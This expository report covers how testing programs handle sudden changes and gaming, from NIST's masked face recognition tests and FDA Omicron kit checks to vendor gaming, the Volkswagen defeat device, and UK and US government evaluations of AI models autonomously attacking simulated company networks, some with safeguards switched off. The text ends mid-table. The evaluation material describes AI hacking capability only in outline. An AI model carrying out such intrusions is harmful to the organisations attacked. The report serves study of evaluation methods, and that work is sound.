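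The FDA was better prepared than NIST had been. It worked with a testing program at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) called Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx), and in January 2021 the two agencies had set up a task force to check tests against new variants. The laboratories and kits were ready, but there were no virus samples yet because these had to come from infected patients, and the US confirmed its first Omicron case only on December 1.

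RADx laboratories began with heat-inactivated samples, which are patient samples heated until they contain no live virus. These were the best samples available at first. The kits detected Omicron in them about as well as they had detected earlier variants.

The next tests used patient samples with live virus. On December 28, 32 days after Omicron was named, the FDA announced that the kits detected the variant but might do so with reduced sensitivity. It said that the earlier tests had used heated samples, and that live virus from patients was the best short-term way to judge how the kits performed. It added that these laboratory tests could not replace clinical studies, which were still under way. The FDA did not say why the two kinds of sample gave different results. One possible explanation is that heating can change a protein's shape, which could affect how the antibodies in a kit bind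 to it.

The clinical evidence was more reassuring. Soni, Herbert and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Rapid Antigen Tests' Performance Between Delta and Omicron Variants of SARS-CoV-2*, followed people who took a home antigen test and a swab for PCR, a more sensitive laboratory test, every 48 hours. The antigen tests worked about equally well on Omicron and Delta, the variant it replaced. Two antigen tests taken 48 hours apart caught roughly half of the infections with either variant, counting from the first positive PCR test. The study had only about 200 infected participants, fewer than a third with Delta, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

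The live-virus result and the home study can both be right. A laboratory can measure the smallest amount of virus a kit detects, but the share of infected people who test positive also depends on how much virus they carry and when they take the test. If Omicron patients had plenty of virus in their noses by the time they used a kit, a small loss of sensitivity in the laboratory would make little difference at home.

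### What a quick test gives up

The FDA's warning came about four times as fast as NIST's first mask report, even though the FDA had to wait for patients to fall ill. The FDA did not have to discover the change itself, because scientists around the world were already sequencing the virus and looking for new variants, while no comparable system watched for changes in how travelers looked. The FDA also published much less. On December 28 it named no kits and gave no sensitivity figures, so the owner of a particular brand learned only that it might work less well. NIST took 134 days but gave error rates for 89 named products, which a buyer could use to replace a bad one.

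In both programs the testers started with a substitute, a drawn mask or a heated sample, because they could get it quickly. More realistic tests then gave different results. Heated samples made the kits look better than live virus did, and the small studies that compared drawn and real masks mostly found that software did better on the drawn ones. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that a substitute copies the part of the change that the tester has thought of, such as a covered nose, and leaves out side effects, such as a camera that fails to focus.

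However, more realistic tests do not always give worse results. For Omicron, the home study of antigen kits came later and was more realistic than the laboratory work with live virus, yet it gave a better result.

Some corrections did not depend on more realistic tests. The most serious one in NIST's work was the discovery that false matches multiply when both photographs show a mask. It came 126 days after the first report but used the same photographs and the same way of drawing masks. NIST could have found the problem in July by also drawing masks on the 1 million stored portraits, which would have meant processing about a fifth as many pictures as testing one more type of mask on the border photographs. Instead, it first varied the height, shape and color of the mask on the new photograph. Those results were useful, but for an airport that stored pictures of masked passengers, one rough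 test with masks on both photographs would have been more useful than testing a second mask color.

When time is short, a tester should therefore try the main ways people will use the system before measuring any one of them in detail. The results will be somewhat less precise, but in the first weeks precision matters less than finding out whether an error has grown a hundredfold.

### What to publish while waiting

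A testing program can publish a useful warning before it runs any new tests. As soon as NIST knew that travelers were wearing masks, it could have noted next to its existing scores that they applied only to uncovered faces. The March 25 edition announced the closure of the test but did not include this warning. A procurement officer comparing error rates in May might have needed it, although experts did not.

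Each limitation of the first results belongs next to the finding it affects. NIST called its July study preliminary and quoted Ngan's reminder that the masks were "digital creations, not the real thing." It was less careful about false matches. The announcement stated without qualification that masks did not undermine this aspect of security, while the full report listed among its limitations that NIST had masked only one of the two photographs. Adding "when the stored photograph shows an uncovered face" would have made the statement correct in July and kept it correct in November.

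Results for individual products are also safer to publish than a summary of the whole field. Grother told Biometric Update that NIST avoids averages because an agency uses one algorithm, and only that algorithm's performance matters to it. NIST's tables gave results for each algorithm, but its press release summarized them as a range of 5% to 50%, which other organizations repeated incorrectly.

Advice can remain valid when a test score no longer does. On December 28 the FDA told people to keep using antigen kits as directed, and to get a PCR test after a negative result if they had symptoms or were likely to have caught the virus. This advice was sound whether the kits had lost a lot of sensitivity or none. In April 2020, NIST could have similarly advised asking travelers to lower their masks briefly, since it already knew that its scores applied to uncovered faces. The federal transport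 order later allowed this for identity checks. Lowering a mask carries some risk of infection, which NIST was not qualified to judge, so it would have had to issue the advice jointly with a health agency.

Finally, a tester should give a date for the next results and announce any change to it. In July 2020 an agency could reasonably have put off its own tests of masked searches because NIST had promised to run some. If NIST had announced in 2021 that it no longer planned to publish the results, police forces and airports would have known they had to run their own tests.

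## Vendor gaming and the rules against it

Many vendors' scores on masked photographs improved sharply in 2020. Buyers could rely on the improvement only if the software had also become better at recognizing people in masks outside NIST's test. Vendor gaming means raising a test score without improving performance in use to the same degree.

A developer could game FRVT in four ways. It could tune its software to the test by submitting many versions and keeping the changes that raised its score. It could train the software on pictures made by NIST's published method. It could send NIST special software that its customers never receive. Or it could build a product that detects a test and behaves differently during it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. NIST's rules do a lot to prevent tuning but much less to prevent training on a published method or sending special software.

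### Secret photographs and rationed scores

If a developer had NIST's photographs, it could tune its software by scoring thousands of versions in private, or store the right answers in the software. NIST therefore uses sequestered data, photographs that it keeps secret from developers. Grother told Route Fifty that this "reduces the opportunities to cheat". A developer has to send a new version to NIST to find out how it performs on those photographs.

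NIST also limits developers to one submission every four calendar months. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, give two reasons: to slow down tuning to the test data and to save computing. The interval was 120 days when NIST announced the continuous test, according to Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test*, and later in 2017 it was apparently three months. At four months, a developer can get three scores a year, but most get far fewer. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* counted 814 one-to-one algorithms from 296 developers between 2017 and September 2022, an average of fewer than three each.

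The number in an algorithm's name roughly indicates how many versions its developer has submitted. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) tells developers to number their software from 000 and add one each time they send NIST a new version. ROC_020, which had the fourth-lowest error rate on mugshots in Biometric Update's March 2026 article, was therefore probably its developer's 21st submission. A company that keeps improving its product will also submit often, so a high number is not evidence of gaming.

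NIST makes it hard for a developer to show only its luckiest result. According to the 2019 FAQs, the main results page lists each developer's two most recent algorithms, even if an older one did better. NIST's 2021 agreement for the search track, *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, lets a developer withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives its software. NIST's iris recognition test is more lenient, since the *IREX 10* page has a table of each developer's most accurate submission, though it also has one of all submissions.

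NIST still gives developers feedback, which also helps them make better products. Brian Martin of IDEMIA told Route Fifty that without the competition NIST creates, face recognition would probably be less advanced. In its 2024 test of face recognition in video, NIST sent developers report cards after a first round and then let each submit up to two more algorithms.

### Checks on who is submitting

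A company could get around the four-month limit by entering under several names, as has happened in another image recognition contest. The organizers of ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs, ran a yearly contest in which software had to name the object in each picture. They allowed two submissions a week to their test server. In June 2015 they announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, and they barred the team for a year.

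Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%. On 100,000 test pictures, such a rate has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 equally good, independent entries would beat its true rate by almost three standard errors, or about 0.18 points, which is most of Baidu's lead. Baidu's entries were surely similar, so the team probably gained less than that from luck. Even so, its result could not be fairly compared with Google's.

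NIST makes it harder for a developer to enter under multiple identities. Every developer must sign a participation agreement, write from its organization's own email address and have what Grother and colleagues call a "non-trivial web presence". The 2021 agreement for the search track also required signed paper originals with business cards attached and banned anonymous entry. A company could still enter through a subsidiary, but it would have to set up a plausible organization for each extra series of scores.

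In October 2026, Singal reported that newcomers to the search track must now also reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching before they can enter. NIST had a similar rule in 2019, when developers had to show high accuracy in the one-to-one test before entering the search test. The threshold is probably meant mainly to save computing, because searching a gallery of millions with software that can't reliably compare two photographs wastes machine time. It may also discourage developers from entering under extra identities, since each identity would need a good one-to-one result before it could get any search score. But meeting the threshold doesn't show how a developer achieved that result.

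### Frozen software with no network access

Software could also adapt during the test. After processing a million border pictures, it might have learned how those cameras distort faces, and its later scores would be better than a new customer could expect.

*Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) requires the software to give the same output for the same input, whatever it has processed before, and says that NIST will test for violations. NIST could do this by running the same pair of photographs at the start and end of a long job and comparing the two scores. If NIST catches a developer breaking the rule, it may stop testing all of that developer's software and describe the violation in its published reports.

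The 2017 plan included a training function that gave the software up to 12 hours to learn from 6,000 images. By 2019, NIST provided no training data. Grother and colleagues explain that vendors almost always ship face recognition software in a fixed state, and customers use it without further training. Freezing the software therefore makes the test more realistic as well as harder to game.

The software must also not contact any server. With a connection, it could copy NIST's secret photographs to the developer or send each comparison to a much larger computer. Under the 2019 FAQs, if the software attempts a connection, NIST stops all the organization's tests and deletes all its test reports. A company that advertises its NIST ranking would lose that ranking for every product it had entered.

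### How much luck can add to a score

Repeated submissions can raise a score by luck alone. How much they can raise it depends mainly on the number of comparisons in the test. If an algorithm has a true false non-match rate (FNMR) of p and NIST runs n independent comparisons of the same person, the standard error of the measured rate is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

NIST's mask studies used 3.2 million such comparisons. If an algorithm would wrongly reject 30 of 10,000 travelers in the long run (p = 0.003), the standard error is √(0.003 × 0.997 ÷ 3,200,000), or about 0.00003. Its measured rate will therefore nearly always be between 29 and 31 per 10,000.

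If all 814 algorithms submitted by September 2022 had been equally good, with a true FNMR of 0.003, the luckiest would have scored a little more than three standard errors below that rate. The table shows how large that advantage would be in tests of different sizes.

| Comparisons of the same person | Standard error | Score of the luckiest of 814 equal algorithms, in rejections per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
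| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.00017 | About 25 |
| 3,200,000 | 0.00003 | About 29 |

In the smallest test, about 40 of the 814 would make no errors, and their developers could claim perfect accuracy. In NIST's test, the luckiest developer would gain one rejection in 10,000.

The comparisons are not fully independent, because the 3.2 million pairs come from only about 1 million people, some of whom are hard to recognize in every picture. In the extreme case where all of a person's comparisons succeed or fail together, there are about 1 million independent results and the standard error rises to about 0.00005, so luck would still matter very little.

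A patient developer could do better by building on lucky results. Suppose each new version fixes a tenth of the previous version's errors but makes the same number of new ones, so it is no better overall. Its measured FNMR will differ from the old one by about 0.000014 in either direction by chance. If the developer keeps a change only when the score improves, it gains an average of about 0.000005 per attempt. After 30 attempts, which would take ten years at NIST's pace, the false gain would be about 0.00016, lowering the score from 30 rejections in 10,000 to a little over 28.

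So a developer would gain almost nothing by luck from one extra submission, and waiving the four-month limit after a sudden change would be fairly safe. NIST reserves the right to change the limit at any time. In October 2026 it announced that it would reset the four-month clock for every participant in its iris identification test when the test reopened on November 30 with a new time limit for processing images.

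### Fitting one collection of photographs

A much larger risk is that developers fit their software to the peculiarities of NIST's photographs. Running more comparisons does not reduce this risk if the photographs all come from the same kind of camera.

For example, many faces in NIST's border webcam pictures are dim. If a developer adjusts its software for dim faces and the software's FNMR falls from 0.0033 to 0.0030, the drop is about seven standard errors and is certainly real for these pictures. A border agency with the same webcams would benefit, but an airport with better lighting might not, and its results might get worse if the changes made the software less accurate on well-lit faces.

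Developers can work toward such a fit without seeing the secret photographs. Grother and colleagues note that visa and passport photographs follow a published international standard, that a public dataset includes sample mugshots, and that sites such as Flickr have plenty of casual pictures. This helps developers prepare for real uses, because real visa photographs follow the same standard. But an algorithm can do very well on one kind of picture and much worse on another, as Yitu's did in March 2020.

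Testing on several collections, as NIST does, therefore protects against this problem better than testing on one large collection. A buyer can be more confident in an algorithm that ranks near the top on visa photographs, mugshots and border pictures than in one that leads on a single collection. The mask test offered less protection because all its pictures came from two sources.

### What happened to other heavily reused tests

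In 2019, two groups of researchers checked whether years of reuse had made scores on popular machine learning tests misleading. One group, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

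The pattern of these drops across models does not fit tuning to the old test pictures. If researchers had mostly been fitting those pictures, the newest models would have gained little on the new ones. Instead, each percentage point gained on the old ImageNet pictures came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the models' ranking stayed nearly the same. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder.

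In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a reason for the drop in accuracy on the new test. Recht and colleagues had asked people whether each picture matched its label, and chose new pictures with about the same level of agreement as the old ones. But only a few people judged each picture, so some unclear pictures got high agreement by luck and entered the new test. Correcting for this explained all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop.

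The other 2019 study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants can submit repeatedly and see their score on one part of the test data, while a hidden part determines the final ranking. If tuning to the visible part were a serious problem, scores would fall sharply on the hidden part, but the study found little evidence of this in most contests.

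These studies are reassuring about tuning in FRVT, whose developers get far less feedback. Anyone could download the ImageNet pictures originally used to compare the models that Recht and colleagues tested, and Kaggle contestants often submit every day. But Kaggle contestants also have a strong reason not to fit the visible scores, because the winners are chosen using hidden data. FRVT developers lack that reason because there is no final round on new photographs. The new test sets in both studies also came from much the same sources as the old ones, so neither study shows how well a ranking holds after a distribution shift such as the arrival of masks.

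### Training on the published mask method

NIST published its method for drawing masks, so a developer could train its software on millions of pictures with the same masks without breaking any rule.

Such training isn't necessarily gaming. Drawn masks hide the nose and mouth as real ones do, so software that learns to rely on the eyes should also improve on real masks. The training becomes gaming to the extent that scores improve more on drawn masks than on real ones. For instance, software might learn that a mask is a flat patch of light blue with smooth edges. A product that first checks whether a face is masked could then miss a patterned mask and treat the cloth as part of the face.

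Neither NIST nor DHS published scores for the same people in both digitally drawn masks and real ones, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the 2020 accuracy gains carried over to real travelers.

The colors that NIST added in its second round partly test whether developers had fitted their algorithms to a single mask color. Cyberlink did better on light-blue masks and worse on red ones, which suggests that it trained on too narrow a range of masks, although these could have been real surgical masks rather than copies of NIST's. Other developers improved on several colors, so they are less likely to have fitted only one.

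NIST could have kept this check for later rounds by publishing the general method but withholding some of the shapes, colors and patterns it used for scoring. Other researchers could then still have checked the method, though they couldn't have reproduced every result, and developers would have had more reason to prepare for masks in general.

### When NIST's copy is not the product on sale

The largest gap in the rules is that vendors can submit software to NIST that is not in production or on sale, as its 2021 agreement confirms. Allowing prototypes makes sense in a program that also tracks research, but it lets a vendor advertise one version's score and sell another version.

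In its search test, NIST (2020) found that one NEC algorithm prepared templates much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people. A vendor might reasonably sell the faster one to a customer with a long queue or cheap computers. But if the vendor quoted the slower one's accuracy, the customer would get twenty times as many misses as it expected.

NIST helps buyers somewhat by publishing each algorithm's speed, memory use and template size along with its error rates. If the top-ranked version takes more than a second to process a face, a buyer can see that it might not suit a busy gate. But buyers cannot tell from these figures whether the vendor will deliver that version.

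To check whether a delivered product uses the algorithm NIST tested, a buyer could compare the outputs of two copies, much as NIST does when it validates a submission. The purchase contract could require the vendor to supply the version NIST tested, and the buyer could then run it and the delivered product on the same photographs. If the scores match exactly, the two almost certainly use the same algorithm. The vendor would have to cooperate, because NIST promises not to give submissions to anyone else without written permission.

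### No documented case in FRVT

There is no documented case of a vendor gaming FRVT. Vendors have criticized the test, but for other reasons. In Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs* (2022), Oosto argues that even NIST's "wild" pictures are clearer and better lit than surveillance video, and FaceTec objects that the test excludes its 3D technology. Both companies had an interest in casting doubt on the rankings, but neither accuses anyone of cheating in the article.

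This is only weak evidence that gaming is rare. A vendor that trained on drawn masks or submitted a special version would have broken no rule, so NIST would have had nothing to report. NIST also could not easily have detected either practice without source code. Even if a vendor did break a rule, NIST might not make it public. The 2017 plan listed publication among the steps NIST would take, but the 2019 FAQs say only that NIST may disclose an attempt to use the network.

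### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Emissions testing provides a well-documented case of a product that detected its test. Before a car could be sold in the US, it had to pass a laboratory test on rollers, following a sequence of speeds that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published. Because the sequence was always the same, results were easy to compare, but manufacturers knew exactly what their cars would have to do.

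Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests by tracking the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the car runs on rollers at set speeds for many minutes while nobody turns the wheel. When the readings fitted this pattern, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the car emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, which covered about 482,000 cars in the US.

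Repeating the standard test would never have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on Californian roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road too, so hills and traffic alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

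Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's Air Resources Board then tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. It also changed the laboratory test by repeating one phase of the standard sequence over and over. Emissions rose as the test went on, even though the car was still on rollers. This small change revealed a problem that the published procedure had missed for years.

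Regulators responded by making their tests less predictable. The EPA kept its standard sequence, but a week after its notice it told manufacturers that it might also test cars in any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet, without saying which. From September 2017, the European Union also required new car models to pass a test on public roads, where weather, traffic and route could vary within set limits. It had been preparing this test since before the scandal. At first, the EU let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because portable equipment is less precise.

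FRVT is harder to predict than the EPA's old test because its photographs are secret, but face recognition software could still detect that it was being tested. NIST runs the software without a camera and through its own standard interface, and the test has included labels that tell the software what type of picture it is processing. Volkswagen needed to detect the test because the EPA tested the same models that customers drove. A face recognition vendor doesn't need to, because it can legally send NIST one version and sell another. Stricter rules against detection would therefore achieve little unless NIST also required vendors to submit the products they sell.

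For face recognition, the equivalent of the road test is a trial of the delivered product at the buyer's own checkpoint. An error rate far above the NIST score would not prove gaming, because a poor camera or a different threshold could also cause it. Testing a second vendor's product can help narrow down the cause, as the BMW did in the road test. Both products would need to run at the same checkpoint, with the same camera and with thresholds set for the same false match rate. If one roughly matches its NIST score and the other does much worse than its own, the buyer has good reason to ask that vendor whether NIST tested the same software.

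## What government tests of general-purpose AI have measured

NIST can sum up a face recognition algorithm's accuracy in two error rates because the algorithm does only one job. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, can do many kinds of tasks, and no government tries to measure them all. Published government tests concentrate on a few abilities that could cause serious harm, especially hacking, and on how far Chinese models trail American ones.

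### Who tests, and on what authority

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests general-purpose AI for the US government. It is part of NIST, which also runs the face recognition test. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By late November the center had a matching new name, CAISSI, but its evaluations still used the old one.

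CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its duties also include guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, two of which are about spreading the use of AI. In its face recognition test, by contrast, NIST ranks vendors from every country under the same rules and is not required to promote any of them.

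The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in 2023. AISI reported research on more than 30 leading systems over two years. It depends on companies' consent and calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. In October 2026 the government said it would consider stronger legal protections, such as a way to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A reporting rule would not by itself require anyone to provide a model for testing.

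Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and to demand the access it needs to do so. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were only four months old in December 2026, and most published results come from the US and Britain.

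| Tester | Authority | Access |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Before release if the company agrees; after release for any model that the public can download |
| AISI | Voluntary agreements | The same, in some cases with safeguards switched off |
| European Commission | The AI Act | On demand, since August 2026 |
| Auditors under the White House accord | A company's own decision to hire them | From December 31, 2026 at the latest |

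The last row comes from a voluntary accord that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027.

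The controls are partly meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). But the companies choose their own auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

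### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in fields from software engineering to cybersecurity. The American models did better on almost every measure, and the best of them solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, according to the trade outlet GovConExec. The 20% could be a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. If DeepSeek's best model solved 50 tasks in 100, the best American model solved more than 60 in the first case and more than 70 in the second.

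Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," according to NIST. As with the 5% to 50% range in the 2020 mask announcement, the sentence most likely to be repeated was much cruder than the results. An agency that wanted a model to summarize documents, for example, would need the model's score on that kind of task and its price.

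CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that the model lagged the frontier by about eight months on a suite of benchmarks. It did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, and was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

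Testers express a gap in months by working out how long ago the leading models reached the trailing model's current score. Ngan and colleagues used a similar measure when they estimated that masks had set face recognition back two to three years. The measure is easy to understand, but it depends on how fast the leading models improve. If American models start to improve twice as fast, a Chinese model that stays the same number of points behind will be only half as many months behind.

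The measured gap also depends on the tasks. Britain's AISI looked only at hacking and found that two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai), performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the public cannot download a closed one. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The American estimate of eight months for DeepSeek doesn't conflict with AISI's, because a model can be closer to the frontier in one field than overall. But a minister who heard both figures could easily think one institute had made a mistake.

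In late July 2026 the two institutes jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. In late November, the newest assessment on CAISI's page covered GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on June 16.

These comparisons are all relative, which limits their use for safety. A model eight months behind the frontier may still be able to help someone break into a hospital's network, particularly if the frontier has moved a long way in that time. Testers have to measure what the model can do against a realistic target to find that out, as AISI has tried to do.

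### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2. The voluntary guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, argues that results are more valid if evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analyzing them.

The advice sounds dry, but it affects what a score means. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 benchmark questions correctly, a score of 70%. If the tester only wants to know how the model does on those 200 questions, the main uncertainty is that the model may answer differently next time, and repeating the test will reduce it. If the tester wants to know how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, the choice of questions matters too. The standard error is then about:

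√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) = 0.032

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%, and another model that scored 73% might be no better. Running the same 200 questions a thousand times would not narrow that range much. This kind of error hardly mattered in NIST's far larger mask studies.

Governments have also begun to agree on methods. A network of ten government bodies, including those of the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU, has published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. A shared method would make it easier to tell whether two institutes' figures differ because of the model or the test.

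### The simulated company networks

Many hacking tests for AI are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text in a small system with a deliberate weakness. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, these puzzles are not very realistic or complex, and they poorly represent the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks of many computers in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself.

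One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps is useful because a model that gets halfway through an attack would otherwise score the same as one that cannot begin.

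OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI was meanwhile working on harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI left no weak route for the model to find.

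AISI announced on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into this network in every completed run. The run counts in the table come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
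|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. No human helped the models in any run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That result made headlines, but it is much better than the model's typical run.

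### Two kinds of delay

Test lag was short for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, OpenAI launched the model about a week after testing began, and AISI published its results roughly two weeks after the launch. By comparison, NIST took 134 days for its first mask report. The lag was longer for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had that model by September 28, when it published a different study of it, so at least 64 days passed between AISI getting the model and the public learning how it performed on Zero Energy.

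AISI could act quickly in November because it already had the network, which had taken five months to design, build and secure. If AISI had started only in late September, when it was already studying GPT-6 Astra, the network would not have been ready until about the end of February 2027. NIST had the same advantage in 2020 because it already had stored photographs.

More seriously, a test can go out of date before it produces a useful spread of scores. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Zero Energy separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models, but both of those scored 12 out of 12, so only time and cost show that GPT-6.2 Astra is the better of the two. If a stronger model arrives in the spring, it can't score any higher.

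NIST can avoid this problem fairly easily in face recognition. When too many algorithms make almost no errors, it can report their error rates at a stricter false match rate, using the photographs it already has. AISI has to build another network, or at least change this one, and models may improve again in the meantime.

AISI also tried to forecast progress by estimating the longest tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. A tester that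 uses such a forecast to schedule its next test network will probably finish it too late.

### What the December result supports

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of the ways the test conditions differed from a real attack. The table gives only the likely direction of each difference's effect, since AISI did not measure the effects separately.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the success rate, compared with real use |
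|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Higher |
| Automated protection ran, but no security team was watching | Higher |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Higher |
| A Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation | Higher |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear |
| No human guided the models, and their budgets were limited | Lower |

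The safeguards were deliberately switched off, which makes sense for measuring what the model could do for someone who got around them. The result does not show what an ordinary subscriber can get the public version to do. OpenAI also gives approved security professionals a version with fewer refusals, through a program called Daybreak. The result probably applies better to them than to the public, although OpenAI still monitors their use.

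Even GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed more than 15 hours, and in that time somebody at a real company might notice the intruder and cut off its access. The test had no security team, so it couldn't measure how often that would happen. But a company with no night staff and nobody reading its alerts is fairly similar to Zero Energy.

The setup error reduced validity the most because it changed what the test measured. AISI had intended the models to break in from outside the network, but the error let them reach internal systems directly. AISI calls this starting point "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence about taking over a network from the inside but weak evidence about breaking in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. It published the error with the result, so readers could draw the narrower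 conclusion immediately, unlike readers of NIST's July 2020 announcement about false matches.

The error also bears on OpenAI's own safety rules. According to OpenAI, one condition for its "Critical" rating for hacking is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out new attacks from start to finish on well-protected targets. AISI said its results supported the rating. The models did use new methods against a well-protected target, and they were given only a goal. It is less certain that they worked from start to finish, because part of the initial work was done for them.

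Some test conditions made the models look weaker. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, since it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

### One network against many targets

Going from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 out of 11 with GPT-6 Astra looks like an enormous jump. A private testing company found a smaller one. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the same two models attempted challenges on real software and hardware, which Irregular sorts by difficulty:

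| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
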